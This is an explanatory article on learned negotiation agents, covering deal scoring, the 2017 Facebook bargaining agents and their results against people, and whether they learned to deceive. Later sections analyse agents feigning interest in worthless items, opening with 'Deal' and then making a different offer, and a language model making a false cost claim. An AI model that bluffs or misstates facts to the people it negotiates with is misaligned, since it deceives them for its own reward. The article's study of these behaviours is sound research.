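# Learned negotiation agents: how they bargain, bluff and drift from English, and whether their skill carries over to new opponents

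## Bargaining games and how a deal is scored

A negotiation agent is a program that bargains with a person or another program until the two reach a deal or give up. A learned negotiation agent gets its behaviour from training, either on records of human bargaining or through repeated practice. Older programs that negotiated in ordinary language translated each sentence into a formal code before choosing their next move. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech trained neural networks to read, plan and reply in English without this translation step.

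Researchers now study the same problem with large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text and can converse on almost any subject. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that schedule meetings, compare offers and haggle over prices for their users, often against someone whose goals conflict with the user's. Researchers use a few definitions to measure numerically how well such an agent bargains.

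### What a deal is worth

Each negotiator has a value function, a private list of points for each item or contract term. A deal's value to a negotiator, *u*, is the sum of the points for everything they get in it. Each negotiator also has a walk-away value, *b*, which is what they get if the talks fail. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

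The surplus is what a deal adds beyond the walk-away values. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a test of language models on exercises from business-school courses, write one side's surplus as

*s* = *u* − *b*

and that side's share of the deal as

share = *s* ÷ (total surplus of both sides).

*How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a job candidate who will accept no less than $70,000 and an employer who will pay no more than $75,000. Suppose they settle on $72,000. The candidate is $2,000 better off than with no deal and the employer is $3,000 better off, so the total surplus is $5,000, of which the candidate gets 40% and the employer 60%. From the salary alone, we could tell very little about who bargained well.

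The range from $70,000 to $75,000 is the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), the set of deals that both sides prefer to walking away. Zhu and colleagues count only deals that leave each side strictly better off, because a side that gains nothing may sensibly avoid the effort and risk of making a deal.

The zone can be empty. If the employer's limit were $65,000, no salary would suit both sides. A deal can also be impossible when the price limits overlap. In one exercise that Zhu and colleagues use, the buyer of a site insists on complete freedom over its future use, while the seller will sell only if the present use continues, so no price would satisfy both. Walking away is the right result, but scoring negotiators by how many deals they close would count it as a failure.

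### One price or several issues

When price is the only issue, the total surplus is fixed. Every dollar that the candidate gains on salary comes from the employer, and bargaining skill shows only in the shares. For games of this sort, Hua and colleagues score the buyer by

buyer's share = (highest price − agreed price) ÷ (highest price − lowest price),

and the seller gets the remainder. Much depends on which prices go into the formula. In one of their games the endpoints are the two sides' walk-away prices, so the result is a true share of the surplus. In another, based on listings from the classified-advertising site Craigslist, the endpoints are the buyer's target and the seller's listing price. A buyer who scores 0.5 there has got halfway from the listing price to the target, which may be more or less than half of the surplus.

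When a negotiation covers several issues, both sides can gain by trading one for another, because they seldom value each issue equally. The Program on Negotiation's *Expanding the Pie* gives the example of a used car whose seller wants a quick sale more than a high price. A buyer who can close fast can offer that in exchange for a lower price, and both can end up better off than if they had bargained over price alone.

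Differences in belief can work in the same way. In one PieArena exercise, an inventor who is optimistic about regulatory approval licenses an invention to a firm that thinks approval unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm puts the chance of approval at 10% and the inventor puts it at 50%. A bonus of $100,000, payable only on approval, then costs the firm $10,000 in expectation and is worth $50,000 to the inventor. If the inventor accepts $30,000 less up front in return for the bonus, each side expects to gain $20,000, even though at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

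A deal is Pareto-optimal when no change to it would help one side without hurting the other. Any other deal wastes value. Zhu and colleagues also measure waste by dividing the total surplus of a deal by the largest total that the scenario allows. Neither measure accounts for how the surplus is split, which a negotiator may care about more. The Program on Negotiation quotes Michael Wheeler of Harvard Business School as saying that 70% of a small pie can be better than half of a slightly larger one.

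### The "Deal or No Deal" game

The game Lewis and colleagues devised is a form of multi-issue bargaining, which *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) describes as a standard set-up in negotiation research. Two players see the same pool of 5 to 7 books, hats and balls, and must divide all of it between them. Each player has a different value function, hidden from the other, that sets how much each book, hat and ball is worth to them. A player's score is the total value of the items they receive.

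The values are random, but the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both. Because of the last condition, the two players cannot both score 10.

The players then take turns chatting freely until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each player then separately enters the division they believe they agreed on. If the two entries conflict, both players score zero. After ten turns, they may also stop without a deal, in which case both again score zero. The walk-away value is therefore 0, so a player's surplus equals their score.

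The conversation matters because the players' values are hidden from each other. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017), a follow-up on the same game, states formally that neither agent can observe the other's value function and each can only infer it through dialogue. A player who keeps asking for the ball probably values it, but might only want the other player to think so.

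To get examples of human play, Lewis and colleagues recruited U.S. workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They collected 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios, each with one pool of items and one pair of value functions. Dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. The two players entered the same division in 80.1% of dialogues, and 76.9% of the agreed deals were Pareto-optimal. The average score was 6.0 out of 10. Two players with identical values could average no more than 5, so people found at least some of the available trades.

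It is still a modest benchmark, because the workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score, and there is no indication that they were experienced negotiators. The researchers kept 252 of the scenarios out of training to test their agents on pools and values the agents had not seen.

The game also leaves out much of real negotiation. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), another study that uses it, points out that the issues and each player's priorities are fixed before the talking starts, whereas real negotiators sometimes change their minds about what they want. The game is attractive partly because it is small. A pool of three books, three hats and one ball can be divided in only 32 ways, so a computer can check them all. A job-interview game that Hua and colleagues use alongside it has five contract terms and roughly 10,000 possible agreements.

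### One deal, worked through

That pool of seven items comes from a conversation between a person and one of the Facebook agents, which Lewis and colleagues print in full. A book was worth 2 points to the person and 1 to the agent, a hat was worth 1 to the person and 2 to the agent, and the ball was worth 1 to each. The whole pool was worth 10 points to either side.

The person first asked for the books and the hats, and the agent claimed the same items. When the person insisted on the books and at least one other item, the agent offered one book and the ball. The person then proposed to take all the books and leave the rest, and the agent accepted. Scoring each proposal with both value functions, which neither side could do at the time, gives the following scores.

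| Proposal | Person's points | Agent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person takes all books and hats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent takes all books and hats | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Person takes one book and the ball | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Person takes all books, agent takes the rest (the deal) | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The final deal is Pareto-optimal. Books were worth more points to the person, who got all of them, and hats were worth more to the agent, which got all of those. The ball was worth 1 point to either, so the deal's total of 13 points is the most that any division of this pool can produce. A deal that gave one side more points and the other no fewer would have to total more than 13, which is impossible.

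A more even-handed split would have been worse. If the person had taken two books, one hat and the ball, and the agent one book and two hats, the person would still have had 6 points, but the agent only 5. Trading the agent's book for the person's hat and ball turns this split into the actual deal, which adds 2 points to the agent's score without lowering the person's.

Since walking away was worth nothing, the shares were 6/13 and 7/13, or about 46% and 54%. A Pareto-optimal deal need not be this balanced. Giving the person all seven items would also have been Pareto-optimal, because every item had some value to the person and losing any of them would have lowered their score.

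Hua and colleagues use a standard that includes fairness. They look at deals that are Pareto-optimal and also envy-free, meaning that neither player would prefer the other's pile. When a player's values add up to 10, that player is free of envy if their own pile is worth at least 5 to them. The best score either side could reach here under both conditions is 7. The agent scored 7 and the person scored 6, one point short, which is the value of the ball.

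### Learning to bargain

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what people said and did. Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, the company's own account of the 2017 project, describes a network trained to predict what a human would say at any point in a dialogue. The training doesn't depend on how many points the human went on to win, so the model copies weak bargaining as well as strong.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, in this case the value of the deal. After each conversation, training makes the words the agent used more likely if the result was good and less likely if it was poor. Because the reward comes only at the end, a clumsy sentence in a successful negotiation becomes more likely too.

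Self-play means training or testing an agent against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as interaction with copies or past versions of the agent. It provides as much practice as the computers can run, without the need to pay human opponents. The Facebook agents practised this way against a frozen model that had learned only to imitate people.

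Cross-play pairs agents that learned separately, to test how each performs against an unfamiliar opponent. Zhu and colleagues use the term for negotiations between different language models, and call a match between two copies of the same model "mirror-play". The same agent can appear quite different in the two kinds of match, because a bargaining score always depends on both agents.

Negotiation is a hard test of machine skill because it has no fixed correct answer, both parties determine the result, and the task gets harder as the counterpart gets better. One agent that Lewis and colleagues trained averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against a model that imitated people and 4.6 against actual people, with failed talks counted as zero in both cases.

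## How the 2017 agents learned to bargain

Lewis and colleagues built four agents from the same neural network. The first only imitated human negotiators. To make it bargain for points, the researchers added reinforcement learning in the second agent, a planning step in the third, and both in the fourth. In the planning step, the agent simulates the rest of the conversation before it sends a message. The fourth agent did best against the imitator, averaging 8.3 points, but its average fell to 4.6 against people.

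### Imitating people

Every human conversation supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example consists of the player's goals *g*, the dialogue *x* and the final deal *o*. The goals are six numbers, the count and value of each kind of item. If a player sees three books worth 1 point each, three hats worth 2 and a ball worth 1, the goals are 3, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The dialogue contains both players' words in order, with markers showing which turns this player wrote and which they read. The deal is also six numbers, showing how many of each item each player gets.

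The network is recurrent, meaning it reads a sequence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of everything so far as a list of numbers. A small recurrent network first summarizes the goals in this way. A larger one then processes the dialogue, using the previous word and the goal summary at each step to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It predicts both players' words, although it is given only one player's goals.

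To bargain, the agent draws words at random according to these probabilities until it produces the marker that ends its turn, then reads the reply. Once either side ends the dialogue, a separate classifier works out the agreed deal. It reads the whole conversation forwards and backwards, learns which words to weight most heavily, and gives a probability for each of the six numbers in the deal. The program enters the most probable division in which every item goes to exactly one player.

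Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the human examples. For one example it is

*L*(*θ*) = − Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₀ … *x*ₜ₋₁, *g*) − *α* Σⱼ log *p*(*o*ⱼ | *x*, *g*)

where *θ* stands for the network's adjustable parameters, *x*ₜ for the word at position *t* and *o*ⱼ for the *j*-th number in the deal. The first sum shrinks as the network gives more probability to the words people actually wrote, and the second shrinks as the classifier gives more probability to the deal they actually made. Lewis and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, which gives the deal half the weight of the words.

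The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In *Deal of No Deal?*, a set of slides on the project, Lewis shows it answering "I'll take everything" with "Sounds good to me!" This happened partly because a counter-offer can be worded in many more ways than an acceptance. The probability of a counter-offer is spread over many sentences, so a short acceptance is often the most likely single reply. When two copies of the agent talked to each other, 76% of their messages were repeated word for word from the training data.

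### Practising for points

Reinforcement learning starts from the finished imitator. One copy, A, goes on learning, while a frozen copy, B, plays the part of the human partner. (When the researchers let both copies learn, the agents drifted away from English.) A and B negotiate, A receives its score *r*, and every word that A wrote gets a credit of

*R*(*x*ₜ) = *γ*ᵀ⁻ᵗ (*r* − *μ*)

*μ* is a running average of the scores so far, *T* is the length of the dialogue and *γ* is a discount of 0.95. The formula in the paper also begins with a sum over A's words, which would give every word the same credit if read literally. The gradient below already contains that sum.

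Scores are never negative, so without *μ* even a poor deal would make the words that led to it more likely. Subtracting *μ*, the average score, makes those words more likely only when the result is better than usual. If the average is 5.5, a deal worth 8 gives A's closing words a credit of about 2.5, and a failed negotiation gives them about −5.5. The discount concentrates credit near the end of the conversation, so any one conversation changes A's opening demand far less than its closing moves. A typical human dialogue in this game runs to about 50 words, and a word 50 places from the end gets 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of the final word's credit.

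The program then adjusts A's parameters in the direction

∇*L* = Σ E[*R*(*x*ₜ) ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₀ … *x*ₜ₋₁, *g*)]

with the sum running over the words A wrote. This is the REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The term ∇ log *p* is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of a word fastest. Multiplying it by the credit makes the step longer for words with more credit, and reverses it when the credit is negative. E stands for an average over the conversations A might have, which the program estimates from the ones it has actually run.

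Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086 simulated conversations. After every four reward updates, they made one imitation update on 16 human examples to keep A's language close to what people write.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The planning method changes how the agent picks a message without altering the network's parameters. It simulates continuations of the conversation, called rollouts, using the network's ability to predict both the agent's words and its partner's.

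1. The agent draws 10 candidate messages from the network.
2. For each candidate, the network continues the conversation to its end 5 times, writing both sides.
3. The classifier reads the deal off each simulated conversation, and the program works out what that deal is worth to the agent. It multiplies the points by the classifier's probability for the deal, to allow for the risk that the two players enter different deals.
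4. The program averages the results for each candidate and sends the message with the highest average.

In symbols, the estimated value of a message *u* is

*R*(*u*) = E[*r*(*o*) *p*(*o* | *x*)]

where E is now the average over the five simulated endings.

Lewis illustrates this with a partner who offers one book and wants to keep the rest. If the agent accepts, both simulated endings are worth 2 points. If it refuses and demands all three hats, the partner gives in completely in one ending, worth 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, worth 6. Refusing averages 7.5 points, so the agent refuses, even where the imitator would probably have accepted. With rollouts, the agent can also choose a message that people seldom wrote, such as a show of interest in a worthless item, if the simulated endings turn out well.

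The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated partner matches the real one. The network has no access to the real partner's values, and it learned to predict replies by training on people who usually reached a deal. In Lewis's example, neither simulated partner walks away after the refusal.

### What happened against people

Lewis and colleagues tested all four agents on scenarios kept out of training, first against the imitator and then against workers on Mechanical Turk. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few appeared to realize they were not. The tables list the agent's score first and its counterpart's second. Overall scores count failed talks as zero, while the Pareto rate covers only completed deals.

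Against the imitator:

| Agent | Overall score | Score in completed deals | Talks ending in a deal | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 7.9 to 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 7.9 to 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 8.8 to 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Against people:

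| Agent | Overall score | Score in completed deals | Talks ending in a deal | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reward training | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Lewis's slides, which carry the title of the published conference version, give the same scores for the agents. The overall average of 4.2 for people who faced the strongest agent should probably be 4.1, which is 57.2% of 7.1.

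Against the imitator, reward training and rollouts each helped, and the combination helped most. Against people, the result depends on whether failed talks are counted. Lewis and colleagues say theirs are the first agents of this kind in which reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with humans, but this holds only for completed deals, where the agent's score rises from 6.2 to 6.4 with reward training and to 8.0 with both methods. When failed talks are included, reward training alone lowers the score from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent with both methods scores 4.6, and because the table gives no margins of error, its 0.1 gap from the imitator means little. Only the agent with rollouts and no reward training clearly scored above the imitator, at 5.2.

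The overall score is the share of talks that end in a deal multiplied by the average score in those deals. The strongest agent earned 29% more per deal than the imitator but closed 25% fewer deals, so their overall scores were about the same. To match the agent that used rollouts alone, it would have needed a deal in 65% of its talks at the same 8 points per deal.

The strongest agent was nevertheless the only one to outscore its human partners, and it did so because they earned less. People averaged 5.8 points against the imitator and 4.2 against the strongest agent, while the agents' own scores hardly differed. The two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 points to 8.8. Judging an agent only on whether it beats its counterpart would reward it for lowering the counterpart's score without raising its own.

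The Pareto rates need the same correction because they leave out failed negotiations, in which neither side gets anything. Multiplying each rate by the share of talks that ended in a deal gives the share of all talks that ended efficiently, which is 51% for the imitator, 47% for reward training, 56% for rollouts and 47% for reward training and rollouts combined. The 8.0 points per deal may also slightly overstate the strongest agent's skill. People presumably walked away most often when its demands suited them badly, so the remaining deals would tend to come from scenarios where both sides could do well.

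In Facebook's public announcement, Lewis and colleagues wrote that their best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators" and that it got the better deal about as often as the worse one. Its narrow lead over its partners fits the second claim. The first is harder to accept, because two people playing each other averaged 6.0 points and the agent averaged 4.6. If the 6.0 leaves out failed talks, including them would lower it to about 4.8, still above the agent's score.

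### Why people walked away

Clumsy English could have driven people off, but the measurements of language make this an unlikely main cause. Lewis and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely words. On the test dialogues the imitator's perplexity was 5.47 and the reward-trained agent's was 5.86, a modest loss. (On the separate set that the researchers used during development, the figures were 5.62 and 6.03.)

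Rollouts changed the agents' choices more than reward training did. Lewis and colleagues checked how highly each agent ranked the message a person had actually sent among 2,083 human messages. The average rank was 522 for the imitator, 518 after reward training, 844 with rollouts and 860 with both methods. They caution that ranking the person's message low need not mean worse language, because the agent may have chosen to say something else. The agent with rollouts alone had the best overall score against people despite its poor average rank.

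The way the agents bargained is a better explanation. Talks with the strongest agent lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 with the imitator, and the agents that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. Lewis shows a conversation in which the agent sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person asks whether it is reading their messages and then ends the talks with no deal.

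Repetition worked because the frozen imitator gave in to it. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* traces this to the training data. About 80% of the human dialogues ended in agreement, so a network that imitates them tends to agree whatever the terms. In one conversation from that study, the only hat was worth 7 points to the imitator, each of three balls was worth 1, and the books were worth nothing. The imitator let a reward-trained agent have the hat and all the balls, and kept two books. The agent scored 8. The imitator scored 0, the same as it would have got with no deal.

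People often chose no deal over a poor one, which may have cost them little. If the pay was the same as during data collection, with a bonus only for a perfect score, they lost no money by refusing a 3-point deal. But in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, people entered a lottery for a bonus that depended partly on their performance, and 19.8% of their talks with the standard reward-trained agent still ended without a deal.

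That study also tested the explanation most directly by changing the practice partner. The researchers trained a new agent against one that had already learned to hold out, and scored both sides zero if a conversation reached 20 messages. Both the new agent and the one trained against the imitator had the same selfish reward. About 100 people then negotiated with each version. The agent trained against the imitator averaged 5.58 points to its partners' 4.70. The one trained against the tougher partner averaged 5.90 to its partners' 6.18, and only 9.7% of its talks failed. The difference between the two agents' own scores was not statistically significant, so most of the measurable benefit went to the people they negotiated with.

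The strongest agent sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a different offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that messages that begin with agreement usually come at the end of the human dialogues and seldom meet an objection. A simulated partner would then tend to accept whatever followed "Deal", which may be how the agent learned the habit.

In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) found that agents trained on fixed sets of dialogues could earn many points or cooperate, but not both. They attributed this to the fixed data, so they had an expert annotate new situations while the agent learned. The resulting agents earned more points and reached more Pareto-optimal deals with both simulated and human partners.

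### Separating the move from its wording

In the 2017 design, the same parameters decide what to offer and how to phrase it, so rewarding good deals also changes the grammar. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the work among three components. Suppose a buyer calls $275 too much for an old television and suggests $150. A parser with hand-written rules reduces this to the move propose(150). A trained manager chooses a reply, such as counter(245), based on the moves so far. A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar context and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the manager, which chooses among fewer than ten types of move and has no control over the wording.

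He and colleagues tested their systems on the books, hats and balls game and on a new task based on Craigslist listings, for which they collected 6,682 human dialogues. People chatted with a system or with another person, and then rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human. These are the results on the 2017 game for imitation and for training to maximise points:

| Partner | Human-likeness | Score, partner to person | Talks ending in a deal |
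|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.6 | 5.5 to 5.3 | 78% |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.8 | 4.7 to 5.0 | 70% |
| Imitation, by moves | 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.0 | 67% |
| Imitation, by moves, with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 to 5.2 | 72% |
| Reward training, word by word | 1.7 | 2.9 to 1.8 | 33% |
| Reward training, by moves | 2.8 | 3.3 to 2.3 | 38% |

Separating the move from the wording raised the reward-trained system's rating for human-likeness from 1.7 to 2.8, but did little for its bargaining. Both reward-trained systems failed to reach a deal in more than 60% of talks, because the one that worked by moves had also learned to insist on its offer. Like Lewis and colleagues, He and colleagues attribute this to the simulated partner, which often agrees after a few turns of insistence, whereas people get annoyed.

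For the Craigslist negotiations, He and colleagues scored a price as 1 if it met the agent's target and 0 if it fell halfway between the two sides' targets. Both reward-trained systems scored 1.00 in the deals they closed, but the one trained on words closed only 31% of its negotiations, and the one trained on moves closed only 22%. The system trained on words had almost stopped conversing, and three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote.

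The word-by-word results do not fairly measure the full 2017 method, because He and colleagues used the original code without the rollouts or the imitation updates between reward updates. They left these out so that all their systems would train on equal terms. On the original game, their reward-trained word system reached a deal in 33% of talks, against 67.3% for the 2017 agent with reward training alone. The missing imitation updates may account for part of that gap, but the two tests also used different workers, and He and colleagues gave failed negotiations a reward of −1.

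The most successful alternative on the original game used no reward training. Its manager predicted the type of move from human data, and hand-written rules filled in the offer. The rules also estimated the partner's values. When the two sides disagreed, the system subtracted each item's estimated value to the partner from its value to the system. It gave up the item with the lowest result and asked for something the partner seemed not to want. Trades like this can raise the two sides' combined score. The system and its partners each averaged 5.2 points, and its human-likeness rating of 4.2 was the closest to a real person's.

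Later work on reward-trained bargaining includes *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), which studies sellers across a range of model sizes.

### Planning over meanings

Two of the 2017 researchers, Denis Yarats and Mike Lewis, also separated what to say from how to say it. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* describes their method, which learns categories of moves from the conversations instead of using hand-written ones. For each pool of items, the network assigns every message to one of 50 codes, then must predict the partner's next message and the eventual deal from the codes alone. A code is therefore useful only if it captures a message's effect on the negotiation. "I need the books and the hat" can share a code with a sentence that offers the balls and asks for the rest, because both propose the same deal.

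Once the codes are in place, one part of the network chooses a code for the next message and another turns it into a sentence. Reinforcement learning can then adjust the first part without changing the second. The codes also improve rollouts. In the 2017 method, the ten candidate messages could be ten wordings of the same offer, so simulating them all gave the agent almost no information. Yarats and Lewis drew each candidate from a different code, so the agent compared different offers.

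The first tests of the effect were conversations between machines. Without reward training or rollouts, the new model averaged 6.75 points against a word-by-word model like the one from 2017, which averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. The new model's perplexity on human dialogues was also slightly better, at 5.24 compared with 5.47. Against an opponent that did no planning, it scored 7.81 with ordinary rollouts and 8.41 with candidates from different codes. The share of dialogues that repeated a message was 12% under the earlier form of reward training and 1% when reward training adjusted only the choice of code.

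Yarats and Lewis then ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, pairing each person at random with one of six agents or another person. People rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Partner | Partner's score | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| New model with rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Word-by-word model with rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| New model with reward training | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Word-by-word model with reward training | 6.01 | 3.52 |
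| New model, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Word-by-word model, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The new model did better than the word-by-word model in every pairing, on both score and language, and rollouts again helped more than reward training. With rollouts, both models outscored the human players. That result is hard to interpret because Yarats and Lewis do not report what share of conversations ended in a deal or whether a failure counted as zero. In the 2017 test, an agent's average score against people could be 8.0 or 4.6 depending only on how failures were counted. Yarats and Lewis still found false agreements, but only in models that used rollouts, and noted that the tactic worked against their own models but would frustrate people.

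## Feigned interest, and what counts as lying in a negotiation

Some of the 2017 agents asked for items worth nothing to them, then gave those items up as though making a concession. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the agents had "learnt to deceive", but their evidence can't establish that. They printed one such dialogue and mentioned "numerous cases", without saying how many or whether the imitator did the same.

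### The hats, the books and the ball

In the printed dialogue, a person bargained with the agent that combined reward training with rollouts. They had four books, two hats and a ball to divide.

| Item | Value to the agent | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Each book | 0 | 1 |
| Each hat | 5 | 2 |
| The ball | 0 | 2 |

The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including four books that would add nothing to its score. The person refused. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person scored 6.

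The agent lost no points by giving up the books, which were worth 4 points to the person. The concession may also have helped the agent keep the hats. If the person had held out for one hat along with the books and the ball, they would have had 8 points and the agent only 5. The final deal was still Pareto-optimal, since every item went to the side that valued it more.

The person was also misleading when they turned down the first offer. They said the ball was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points to them. They may only have meant that 2 points was too little, but taken literally, this is the only false statement in the conversation. The agent made a demand that would lead most people to assume it valued the books, but it never said so, and its later claim to need the hats was true.

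### How reward can produce a bluff

An agent with rollouts can find this tactic just by comparing simulated endings. Suppose it has the values in the table above and is choosing between an honest opening and an exaggerated one. The endings below are invented for illustration, and they leave out the risk that the two players enter different deals.

| Opening | Five simulated endings | Average score |
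|---|---|---|
| Asks for the hats, offers the rest | Partner accepts in two (10 points each) and holds out for one hat in three (5 each) | 7 |
| Asks for the hats and books, offers the ball | Partner accepts in one (10), accepts after the agent gives up the books in three (10 each), and walks away in one (0) | 8 |

The agent sends the exaggerated demand because that demand has the higher average score, even with one failed negotiation. It lets the agent later concede four books that are worth nothing to it, whereas after the honest opening the agent could concede only a hat worth 5 points to it.

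This advantage depends on a simulated partner that answers concessions with concessions of its own. If the partner took the books and still insisted on a hat in the three endings where the agent gives them up, the agent would score 5 in each. The average would fall to 5, and the honest opening would have the higher average.

Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires hypothesising about the other side's beliefs. The calculation above involves no such hypothesis, since the network predicts words and the program adds up points. A person might well give way because they believe the books mattered to the agent, but the agent needs only the statistical pattern that agreement tends to follow a concession.

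Reward training without rollouts could teach the same tactic, though with a weaker signal. In a practice conversation like the printed one, the opening demand would end 27 words before the conversation did. At a discount of 0.95 per word, the last word of the demand would receive about a quarter of the credit given to the last word of the conversation.

Rollouts are also limited, because the agent can only choose among the ten messages its network produces. Lewis and colleagues expected deceptive messages to have a low probability, because people in the training data were "generally honest". The program also sharpens the network's probabilities when it draws words, which makes rare messages even rarer. A demand for everything but the ball was therefore probably not rare. It is an ordinary opening bid, and people may have written many like it.

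### Did the agents learn it?

*AI Deception*, a survey of known cases by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), describes the result as a "deceptive plan" to feign interest in some items and later pretend to compromise. The agent with rollouts does plan its messages, but the same dialogue could have arisen in other ways.

The agents may have copied the tactic from people. The workers were told to try hard to get as many points as they could, and the person in the printed dialogue called a 2-point ball worthless. Lewis and colleagues give no figures to support their remark that people were generally honest.

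The demand may also have been a mistake. The books were worth nothing to the agent, so if the partner had accepted the opening offer, the agent would have scored the same 10 points as it did without them. The reward therefore gave it no direct reason to leave them out. A network that tracked its item values poorly would often ask for worthless things, and whenever a partner refused, its next offer would look like a compromise.

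Counting bluffs would help separate these explanations. A researcher would have all four agents play the same scenarios against the same partners, and record how often each agent opens by asking for an item worth nothing to it and later gives that item up. The researcher could do the same count on the human dialogues, because the data include each player's values. If the imitator bluffed about as often as people and the other agents bluffed no more than the imitator, copying would be the likely source of the bluffing. A higher rate in the agents with reward training or rollouts would point to reward.

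The count would have to be per opening demand rather than per dialogue, because the strongest agent had longer dialogues, which left more time for concessions of every kind.

Ruling out error takes a further check. The researcher could change the value of the books in the agent's input, and nothing else, then see whether its demands change. If they stayed the same, the agent was probably not using the values at all. The researcher could also retrain the agent against a partner that never reciprocates concessions. A bluff learned from reward should then fade.

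Lewis and colleagues released their code and data, so anyone could run these tests, but no published study appears to have done so. Comparable data on human players exist for Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances through private messages and often break them. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses twelve games in which the players marked whether each message contained a lie. Deceptive moves, the category of lie closest to bargaining, made up fewer than 1.7% of all messages. The players' labels give some evidence of intent, which the Facebook data lack because they contain only words, values and deals.

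### What counts as deception

Even with a full count, people could disagree about whether the agent deceived anyone. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) review the philosophical dispute in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Deceiving traditionally means causing someone to believe what is false, but that definition also covers honest mistakes. Some philosophers therefore require that the deceiver intend to create the false belief. Others also count omissions, such as letting someone keep a false belief.

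A three-part definition by Ward and colleagues, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies to algorithms, makes the disagreement easier to see. One party deceives another about a claim if

1. it intentionally causes the other's decision or action,
2. the other believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
3. it does not itself believe the claim.

For algorithms, the 2026 paper replaces believing a claim with acting as though it were true. In the printed dialogue, the claim would be that the agent valued the books. Its program scored the books at zero and it gave up all four at the first refusal, so it did not act as though the claim were true. We don't know whether the person believed the claim, since Lewis and colleagues do not report asking. The agent with rollouts chose its message for the replies it predicted, so it arguably influenced the person's decision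 intentionally. But it did not aim to create a false belief, which the stricter philosophers require.

Another survey, *AI Deception* (2025), which shares its main title with Park and colleagues' work, uses a functional definition that leaves out intention. An AI system deceives when its words or actions lead someone to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system. A demand made in error could therefore count as deception if it misled the person and benefited the system, while a deliberate lie that the listener saw through would not. This definition suits research on machines because researchers can apply it without settling whether a network has intentions. But they need evidence about the listener's beliefs, which the 2017 study did not collect.

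Bargaining also has its own conventions. In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* essay, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", Albert Carr compared business to poker, where players expect bluffs and do not hold them against one another. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 is more precise. It forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the official comment, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept are ordinarily exempt, because negotiators do not take them as statements of fact.

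By this standard, neither side in the printed dialogue did anything wrong, because the agent's demand and the person's remark about the ball both concerned what an item was worth to the speaker. Similarly, a seller who could accept $40 but refuses to go below $50 is bluffing about what they want, whereas one who says the goods cost $50 when they cost $30 is misstating a fact.

Recent language models sometimes lie when they negotiate. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) prints a negotiation between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as buyer and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as seller that includes a false claim about cost. The seller rejected a final price of 26, which would have given it 3.6 of the 4.2 points of surplus, and both sides got nothing.

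### Measuring what the listener believes

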